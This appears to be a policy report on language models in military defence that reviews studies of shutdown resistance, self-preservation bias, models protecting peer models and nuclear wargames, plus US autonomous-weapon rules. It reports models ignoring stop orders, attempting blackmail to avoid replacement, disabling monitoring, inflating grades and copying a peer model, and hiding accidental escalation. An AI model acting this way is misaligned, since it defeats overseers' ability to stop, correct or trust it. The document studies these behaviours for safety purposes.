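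Other accounts give a very different last figure. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that the strict wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent, and Chin puts that last figure at about 90. The position of the instruction may explain the gap. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models resisted more when the instruction moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds instructions that a developer writes in advance. That would be a problem for a weapon, because the system prompt is the natural place for standing orders about who may stop it.

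Palisade Research also had a language model control a robot dog, with instructions to patrol a room that contained a large red shutdown button. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown after seeing a person press the button. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common, but the model still sometimes resisted in simulated trials. Patrolling a room is a little like guard duty, though the dog had no attacker to face and no authority to use force.

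### The unclear-instructions explanation

Researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the maths test and concluded that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. The user had told them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, without saying which mattered more. The paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of five conditions.

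| Instructions and timing | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No mention in advance, but the shutdown order comes after the task is finished | 100% |

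OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. The 7 per cent in the first condition looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early.

Gemini's written reasoning fits the explanation. When it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. If Gemini valued survival for its own sake, it should have resisted more when the researchers threatened to wipe it, and at least sometimes after the work was done, but it did neither.

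Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions did not always prevent resistance. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test, it worked less well than theirs, which also told the model how to let the shutdown happen. They concluded that the maths test can't reveal a mild preference for survival because small changes of wording affect the results so much. They also accepted that resistance might return in a modified test. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000.

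One reader of the DeepMind post objected that the models might have recognized that avoiding shutdown would help with the task but given more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, the clearer prompt outweighed the motive without removing it, and developers cannot write such a prompt for every situation. One of the researchers replied that the motive was narrow, since shutdown would have stopped this particular task, and that the results gave no sign of a general tendency to avoid shutdown.

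The findings agree more than they seem to. Instrumental self-preservation requires no attachment to survival, so a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths is an example of it, even if its instructions were unclear. The DeepMind results are evidence against a strong trained tendency to stay on, because a model with that tendency should have resisted shutdown even after finishing the task.

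The DeepMind remedy is also risky for a defensive system, because a model that puts stopping above everything else would obey a forged stand-down order.

### Newer models and orders they can verify

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, inserted a shutdown request partway through records of AI agents doing programming work and observed what each model did next. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials.

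Models ignored, postponed or refused 0.8 per cent of the requests in one set of programming tasks, 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded from real developers, and 3.6 per cent in a set of command-line tasks. The table gives results for the command-line tasks, including shorter runs without the signature check and a separate trial in which the researchers hid a fake request in data that the model would read.

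| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

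Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both genuine and fake requests to stop, while Anthropic's Fable 5 rarely obeyed fake ones but ignored 23 per cent of genuine ones. If half of the stand-down orders reaching a missile battery were forged, these rates suggest that Gemini's behaviour would do less damage than Fable's only if ignoring a genuine order were at least about four times as harmful as obeying a fake one. This estimate is rough because the genuine and fake requests reached the models by different routes. But the signature check cut Fable's failures on genuine requests to zero, which is good evidence for authenticating stand-down orders.

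Some models carried on even after checking the signature, so doubt about the sender cannot explain their behaviour. These cases made up 61 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions, or a little under 1 per cent of all the trials there. Models often gave unfinished work as the reason. Kimi K3, for example, postponed one verified shutdown because it had completed a fix but not submitted it. In other cases, models misread the request. When told to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its budget, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

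Grok 4.6 did much better in Biyani and colleagues' test than Grok 4 did in Palisade's, but the tests are too different to measure the improvement. Biyani and colleagues tested only whether a model stops when asked, so a model that had talked its operator out of asking would have scored perfectly.

### Agents facing replacement

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies as office assistants with access to a fictional firm's e-mail. In one scenario, the assistant learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day, as well as something embarrassing about the executive. According to Chin, several models, including Claude Opus 4, attempted blackmail. Telling them not to made blackmail less common but did not stop it. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

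Claude attempted blackmail more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it suspected a test. Laboratory rates might therefore understate how often a model would attempt blackmail in deployment. But other details of each run may have influenced both the model's belief and its behavior, so the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference.

The wording of the goal seems to matter a great deal. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind revisited such findings in March 2026 and traced them largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without that language, scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared. In an earlier test by Apollo Research, another evaluation group, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs when it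 had a strongly worded goal, and in under 1 per cent without one.

The DeepMind researchers added that businesses almost never write prompts that stress a goal like that. Armed forces might, because a commander could order a system to protect a harbour at all costs without thinking about how that wording affects the system's response to shutdown.

Training can also reduce the behaviour. Chin describes a 2026 follow-up in which Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Chin warns that the same motive will come back in another form, and cites four other kinds of misconduct that Anthropic has since found. At least two of these, helping a user commit fraud and encouraging a user to share private information, have no obvious connection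 with staying in operation.

### Swapping the incumbent and the candidate

A model that says it doesn't mind being replaced may only have learned to say so. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models made consistent decisions about replacement. They gave each model the test scores of two AI systems, one in service and one proposed as its replacement, and asked whether to make the change. The replacement was up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged the same scores twice, once as the system in service and once as the candidate.

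The *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which a model keeps the old system when it is the old system, but recommends the new one when it is the new one. Over 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. A fast version of Grok 4 had the highest rate, 77.7 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, 3.5 per cent. Newer models did not always have lower rates. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent.

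A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, so the lower figures should be read with caution. But random answers would make a model vote against itself in both roles just as often, and that was extremely rare. The models also cited the costs of switching when they were the incumbent and dismissed those costs when they were the candidate.

An instruction to accept replacement cut the rate from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent for one version of Qwen3-30B, and from 33.2 to 3.2 per cent for a version that reasons at length before answering. Describing the new system as a refined version of the old one also reduced the bias. The bias persisted when the old system was a known security risk, though it was weaker in some models.

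The main doubt is whether this is self-preservation or role-play. A model told that it is the incumbent may argue the incumbent's case as a lawyer would, without having any tendency to resist when someone actually switches it off. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this with a neutral version, in which the model compares two systems from outside. Models in the candidate role mostly made the same choices as in the neutral version, while the most biased models chose differently as incumbents, so they were defending their position more than promoting themselves. This identifies the bias more precisely but doesn't rule out role-play, because a model playing the incumbent would also defend its position.

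A low score isn't always good either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including models with lower test scores. If a defensive system deferred so readily, an enemy would easily persuade it to go out of service.

### Protecting another model

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses tested whether models protect each other. As Kahn describes the study, one model had to grade a second model's work or manage the files that contained the second model, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the second model's shutdown. The first model had no instruction to prevent this, but all seven models tested sometimes did, by inflating scores, interfering with the shutdown or saving a copy of the other model.

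Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it had information about another model, and in 1 per cent when it did not.

The assigned task can't explain this, because protecting the other model meant doing the task badly. The prompts also lacked the emphasis on goals that Google DeepMind had blamed for earlier results. This suggests that the models acquired the tendency in training, though it may not be about survival. Song said the cause was unknown, and possible causes include role-playing and applying a lesson about not harming others too broadly. Role-playing is plausible because the scenarios involved a fictional AI company, but Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved similarly when the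 team ran it in software that companies use to build agents.

This matters for the NATO design because its defensive agents judge one another. In the imaginary 28-second attack, Blue-17 destroyed a friendly agent on weak evidence. An agent built on one of these models might make the opposite mistake and report that a compromised partner was healthy so that nobody would shut the partner down.

### Training data with an unintended effect

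Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) show in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* how developers might accidentally train a model to resist shutdown. They searched for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. They had trained a very small model on each set, but 72 per cent of the sets had the same effect on all five other models they tried.

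The researchers were looking for these effects, so the collection doesn't show how often they arise by chance. A subset of 64 sets gives a better indication. The team chose eight sets for each behaviour and asked machine-learning researchers to predict what each set would do. About two-thirds of the 64 made the model more likely to give answers that resisted shutdown. The team had designed only eight for that purpose, so at least 34 sets designed for other behaviours also had this effect.

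Some of this has an innocent explanation. Before the extra training, the model often responded to questions about shutdown with a stock disclaimer, and almost any training may have made it more willing to answer them. The tests also measured single written answers, and none of the models faced a real shutdown. The human experts' predictions were right 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, so reading a defensive agent's training data would be a poor safeguard. Comparing the agent's behaviour before and after training would be more reliable.

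### Which kind of self-preservation each test can detect

None of these tests included a self-protection rule like the one the NATO design requires, so they don't measure the effect of such a rule. The table shows what each test could detect.

| Test | What it could detect | What else might explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade, maths problems | Instrumental self-preservation | Unclear instructions |
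| Google DeepMind, shutdown after the task | Trained self-preservation, which it did not find | The model may not have believed the threat |
| Biyani and colleagues | Instrumental self-preservation, mainly when the model had verified the order | Misread requests |
| Anthropic, replacement | Instrumental or trained, without separating them | Goal-stressing prompts and few other options |
| Migliarini and colleagues | A trained bias in favour of the incumbent | Role-play |
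| Potter and colleagues | A trained tendency to protect other models, and itself in their company | Role-play, or lessons about avoiding harm |
| Ye and colleagues | Trained self-preservation, by comparing models before and after | Greater willingness to answer |

The evidence is strongest for instrumental self-preservation, because models have repeatedly kept working after being ordered to stop and given the unfinished task as their reason. The evidence for trained self-preservation is suggestive at best. In the cleanest test, where models were ordered to shut down after finishing their work, three models, all from 2025, showed no sign of it.

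### What carries over to defence

These results have little relevance to Aegis or Patriot, whose software follows fixed rules. They are more relevant to a cyber-defence agent, which could well use a language model as its planner. Such an agent's task would remain unfinished as long as an attack was possible, and the agent would have better reasons than a programming assistant to doubt an order to stop.

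A model can also fail to stop without resisting. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent halt orders to agents checking a server's health. Two older OpenAI models never stopped in 40 trials. They never mentioned the order when it appeared among the output of their own commands, and although they always mentioned it when it arrived as a message in the conversation, they still finished the job first. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

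Munirathinam then moved the stop mechanism outside the model. A separate program watched for a halt message and ended the session as soon as one appeared. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, whereas the models stopped on their own in only 28 of 120 trials on the same task. *The Law of Stop* argues that a model's output has no effect until another program carries it out, so whoever controls that program's permissions can halt the system. Such external control is the software counterpart of the Fire Inhibit Switch on an Aegis ship.

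Munirathinam designed the halt signal for cooperative settings, not as a defence against attackers. In a war, the enemy would try to send it too, so a military version would need to authenticate the signal. The program would also have to be aboard the vehicle, somewhere the agent could not alter it. Stopping an agent that had copied itself to other machines would require the program on each of them.

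### A test of defence authority

No published test appears to give a language model authority to defend or retaliate and then order it to stand down. The closest may be *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), in which false instructions led agents to shut down a crew's life support. The sender's apparent authority mattered far more than the lethality of the request.

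A direct test would give the same model two jobs in a simulation. In one, it would defend a harbour from missiles, with authority to fire. In the other, it would route delivery vans to the harbour. Stopping early should lose the same number of points in both jobs. Otherwise, the model might resist shutdown more when defending the harbour only because it had more points to lose. In some runs, the model would also be allowed to strike back at the attacker.

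| What varies | Settings | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-down order | Genuine or forged | The model can tell them apart |
| Time to respond | 5 seconds, 1 minute or 15 minutes on a simulated clock | Haste causes the error |
| Backup | An identical system is ready, or none is | Resistance is instrumental if a backup ends it |
| Moment of the order | During the attack, or after the mission has ended | Resistance after the end points to a trained habit |
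| Self-protection rule | Present or absent | The rule itself causes resistance |

Checking a signature should take time on the simulated clock, perhaps four seconds. A model with five seconds would then have to give up an attempt at interception to find out whether an order was real. If a model with 15 minutes didn't check, lack of time wouldn't explain it.

Disobedience would sometimes be correct, as the forged-order calculation showed. The researchers could tell the model how often the enemy forges orders, and that obeying a forgery is as bad as ignoring a genuine order. Refusing an order that was 95 per cent likely to be genuine would then be a clear error, and the researchers could test whether the model made it more often when defending the harbour than when routing vans.

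The differences might be small, so the test would need many runs. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 2 to 4 per cent requires about 1,140 runs in each condition. Two jobs, two kinds of order and three time limits make 12 conditions, or about 13,700 runs for each model before adding the other variations. This is feasible, since Biyani and colleagues ran 9,000 for each model they tested. The researchers would also need many different scenarios, because repeating one battle a thousand times would mostly show how the model handles that battle.

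Experiments should also let the model affect whether the stand-down order arrives, for example by giving it control of its own radio. This would catch a model that avoids receiving the order instead of disobeying it.

Models might recognise a scenario set in an imaginary harbour as a test and behave better than they would in real use. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to think a session was a test if it was recorded from real developers than if it was built from standard benchmark tasks. Armed forces could supply similar material from logs of their exercises, with a stand-down order inserted where an officer might really have sent one.

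## Language models in command of simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have let language models command nuclear forces in games, though nobody appears to have run the harbour test. The models in these games are allowed to strike first, so their authority goes beyond retaliation. The games can show whether a deadline or a threat to national survival makes a model quicker to use force, but they can't measure shutdown resistance because nobody tries to switch the models off during play.

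### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a value that the models could not see. A full-scale conventional assault was worth 80, a nuclear test 250, a first nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the action with the higher value generally gained territory, and a large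 enough lead won the game.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side chose an action at 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. Three-quarters of the games reached 850. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing.

The headline figure of 95 per cent includes threats against cities, at 850 and 950. By Payne's account, models made such threats three times without anyone having used a nuclear weapon. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives 95 per cent as the share of scenarios with threats of nuclear strikes. A game contained about 31 choices on average, and if each had a 9 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 95 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear choice. The models could therefore have been restrained on most turns and still produced this result,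 although in a real crisis a single nuclear strike would be a catastrophe.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, never a milder one. A writer on the forum LessWrong objected in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that this rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, which Payne also reports. GPT-5.2 had chosen actions rated 725 and 950, and the software raised both to 1,000, the rating for all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war itself, and it did so once.

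When a model's action accidentally went further than intended, the software notified the model, and the prompt suggested considering whether to disclose the accident. This happened on 46 turns, and no model ever told its opponent. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which is how a flash war could start. During the false alarms of 1980, by contrast, American officers telephoned one another to check whether the warnings were real.

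### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
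| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline. It reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance about three times in 1,000. Claude and Gemini were already aggressive and stayed about the same, so Claude's losses had more to do with its opponent's behaviour than its own. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the second-to-last turn and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

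GPT-5.2's reasoning made sense under the game's rules. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits it was behind, and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It used a nuclear weapon and won. If a player who waits still has a 30 per cent chance of recovering later, a nuclear gamble makes sense only if it works more than 30 per cent of the time. On the last turn, waiting has no chance of success, so even a gamble with a 5 per cent chance is better, provided that all defeats count the same. For a real government, defeats do not all count the same, because losing a mineral concession is far better than a nuclear war.

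These deadlines also differ from the ones that a warship's crew faces. The models were told when the game would end, but a model went through the same steps of reasoning on the last turn as on the first. The results are therefore evidence about how models act when they have nothing left to lose, but provide little evidence about how they would act with 15 seconds to decide.

### When the state's survival is at stake

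In two of the four deadline scenarios, the losing side faces destruction. In "First Strike", intelligence suggests that the enemy will soon launch a nuclear attack, and the side that strikes first will probably survive. In "Regime Survival", the enemy plans to overthrow the government and imprison or execute its leaders.

Both briefings push the player towards nuclear weapons. The first says that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and the second that "all options must be considered". Gemini followed the first in a game against GPT-5.2 and chose all-out war on the fourth turn. Claude, given the same briefing, noticed that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and later won.

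The effect of these stakes is hard to separate from the effect of the deadline. Leaving out the two accidents, GPT-5.2's highest actions ranged from 725 to 950 when survival was at stake, and from 450 to 950 in deadline games about minerals or territory. GPT-5.2 played only two games in each scenario, so the difference could easily be chance. But the mineral games show that it would use nuclear weapons even without a threat to national survival.

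Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. He argues that time pressure is still the better explanation, because GPT-5.2 changed in the same way across all four deadline scenarios. He also mentions earlier rounds of "First Strike" without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated. Those rounds would be the fairest comparison, since the stakes were the same, but he gives no figures for them.

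### Eight models, five answers each

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about a crisis or war and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times.

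In the crisis scenarios, a model recommends one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There are no right answers, and the main score is the share of answers that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
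| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 0.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5% | 0.9% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 0.7% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 49% |

Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, and also recommended nuclear use most often. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42 per cent of crisis prompts when asked repeatedly, so a headquarters might get very different advice if it asked again.

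The nuclear share depended more on which country the models advised than on the added sentences. Averaged across models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

The benchmark tested existential stakes by adding two sentences, one warning of a threat to the nation's survival and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Together, the sentences increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. The survival warning never appeared without a suggested strike, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the suggestion. It did not test deadlines.

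Neither study compared models with people. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. Those models are now several generations old and the game had no nuclear options, so we can't infer from that experiment whether a human player would have used fewer nuclear weapons in Payne's games.

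### The last move of a losing game

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) kept the deadline fixed and varied who was winning. A model advises a nuclear-armed country on the final move of a board game against an opponent that cannot retaliate. The prompt says the leadership expects to win, and a nuclear launch always wins. The study ran nine models 30 times on each position, in English.

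On average, the models launched in 64 per cent of runs when they were winning, 77 per cent when the sides were level and 88 per cent when they were losing. But the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when winning or level but launched in 90 per cent of runs when losing. GPT-5.2 and two other models launched in every run.

GPT-5.2 is the only model that appears in all three studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers to the benchmark's crisis questions, but it used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's deadline games and launched in every English run of Touchent's game. A single figure for GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons would mean very little without a description of the task.

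Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was winning. Telling it to write its analysis in English, which was already the language of the prompt, raised the rate to 93 per cent. When told to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37 per cent.

### Whether the model or the game causes the escalation

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the models' escalation to training material full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory, with relatively little about de-escalation.

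League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that AI models escalate in simulated crises because of the simulation's rules. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries played by AI. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They began using nuclear weapons only when the analysts gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. Google DeepMind likewise traced scheming largely to prompts that stressed the goal.

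League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. But Payne's rules reward escalation directly, because the higher action usually gains territory. This may explain why no model made concessions, since a concession could only bring defeat closer.

The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted all 40 turns. Payne responds similarly to the objection that he had primed the models with a Cold War script, noting that each model played both countries and its style stayed much the same whichever one it led.

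Role-play still seems to account for some of the models' behavior. The briefing describes one leader as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase when explaining its tactics, so its reputation as the reckless player came partly from the role it was given. Payne's answer explains the differences between models better than it explains the overall level of aggression, which the instructions shared by all the models could have raised.

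Another objection is that games this abstract reveal little about real crises. An analyst raises it in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, and prefers detailed scenarios that draw on exercises with human players. Payne accepts that nobody is proposing to give chatbots the nuclear codes, but argues in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that the results matter because models are starting to advise human strategists and will soon help with combat decisions at lower levels.

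### The survival of the state and the survival of the model

None of this is evidence of self-preservation. The survival GPT-5.2 wrote about was that of an imaginary government, and the outcome of the game had no effect on whether the model kept running. A human player who wanted to win might have made the same moves.

The games are indirectly relevant to shutdown. In the forged-order calculation, a model that expects certain defeat on the next turn might estimate a very large loss from obeying a forgery, and so disobey an order it would have followed an hour earlier. This is only a prediction, because no operator in these games ordered a model to hold fire.

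### How far pressure moves a model

| Pressure | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline, GPT-5.2 (Payne) | Games reaching 450 or above | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Survival warning and suggested strategic strike, average of eight models (Jensen and colleagues) | Answers recommending a nuclear threat or use | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| The same, DeepSeek, the largest effect | The same | 15.8% | 24.0% |
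| Losing instead of winning on the last move, average of nine models (Touchent) | Runs ending in a launch | 64% | 88% |
| The same, Claude Opus 4.6, the largest effect | The same | 0% | 90% |

Pressure makes some models more likely to use force. The effect was largest when a model was about to lose a game it had been told to win, and much smaller when it answered a question about a state in danger. Several models barely changed, some because they already used force almost every time.

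League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model, varying only whether the players have set goals and whether they choose from a menu. Adding a deadline and a threat to survival, and switching each on and off separately, would answer the question Payne's games leave open. To test a defensive system, the researchers would also need a clock that runs while the model generates its response.

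Armed forces that test an AI adviser could already include scenarios in which it is losing and has little time left. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 looked like the safest of the three models. Testers who ran only those games would have missed how it behaved when it was losing and had one turn left.

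## US rules for time-critical defence and the supervisor they rely on

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but American policy does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but may then leave it to operate without a human in the loop.

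The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and sets out how to get such a weapon approved. The text doesn't support a Defense Department official's statement in June 2026, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

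### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it both times. The research chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second.

Several checks in the US rules concern shutdown and correction. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and engineers must show that they can quickly reprogram the system if it does something unintended. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and try realistic enemy countermeasures. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets "substantially differ" from the approved version. If developers retrain a weapon's AI model every few months, officials' interpretation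 of that phrase could determine whether each new version needs a review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review.

| Exempt weapon | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | An operator selects the targets, and the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Local defence of installations and platforms with people on them | Operator-supervised, aimed at equipment, and used to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" |
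| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Operator-supervised and aimed at equipment |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | Aimed at equipment |

A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one. The directive doesn't define "time-critical" or give a number of seconds. The second row describes the automatic modes that warships use against missiles, and covers only interception. A system that could also strike the launch site without a new human decision would need senior review.

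Exempt weapons must still pass tests and legal reviews and allow for human judgement. But the directive does not apply at all to autonomous cyber capabilities. It would therefore not cover an American version of NATO's cyber-defence agent, even if the agent could plan, copy itself and destroy software on another machine.

The deputy defense secretary can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

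### One machine defending another

The exemption for defending uncrewed machines was new in 2023. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempted supervised autonomous defence from senior review only when it protected "manned installations" or "manned platforms". The analyst Zachary Kallenborn said in Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop a gun-carrying robot dog.

The new exemption is looser than the one for crewed ships. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or the defence to be local, so the weapon could be on another machine some distance from the vessel it protects. It also refers to "defending" the vessel instead of intercepting an attack. This might allow a weapon to fire at the boat that launched a missile as well as at the missile, which would come close to authority to retaliate.

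Exempting uncrewed vessels is backwards in one respect, because the usual reason for letting a ship's defences fire automatically is that hundreds of people may die if an officer takes too long. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard, so its owner can more easily accept a delay. A defender of the exemption could reply that some uncrewed vessels protect crewed ships. They could also point out that the weapon may aim only at equipment, but that includes crewed patrol boats and helicopters, since the directive does not limit the exemption to empty targets.

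The main safeguard is supervision. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene" before it does unacceptable damage. Because this definition concerns only the weapon's design, a weapon on an uncrewed vessel still meets it when an enemy jams the radio link and nobody can intervene.

The 2012 directive dealt with part of this problem by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves after losing contact. The 2023 version has no such sentence. A weapon that chose its own targets would count as autonomous and ordinarily need senior review, but it would be exempt from that review if its purpose was to defend an uncrewed vessel.

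An enemy might also want the weapon to fire. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents with hastily fielded systems so that host countries would restrict American bases and flights. He was writing about autonomous weapons in general, but a self-protection rule would suit this tactic well. If a guard boat fires at anything that approaches quickly, an adversary can cause an incident by getting something the boat should not hit to speed towards it.

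More such machines are coming. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for uncrewed forces operating by 1 October 2027. The month before, the defense secretary had issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

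### Whether an uncrewed vessel may fire to save itself

An exemption from review doesn't make a shot lawful. In a war, an enemy warship is generally a lawful target whether or not it is attacking, so an uncrewed vessel does not need a right of self-defence to fire at it. Peacetime cases are harder. In August 2022, an Iranian naval ship towed a small American surveillance drone boat in the Persian Gulf and released it after a US warship arrived. If the drone boat had carried a gun and followed a self-protection rule, it might have fired on a crewed ship to avoid being towed away.

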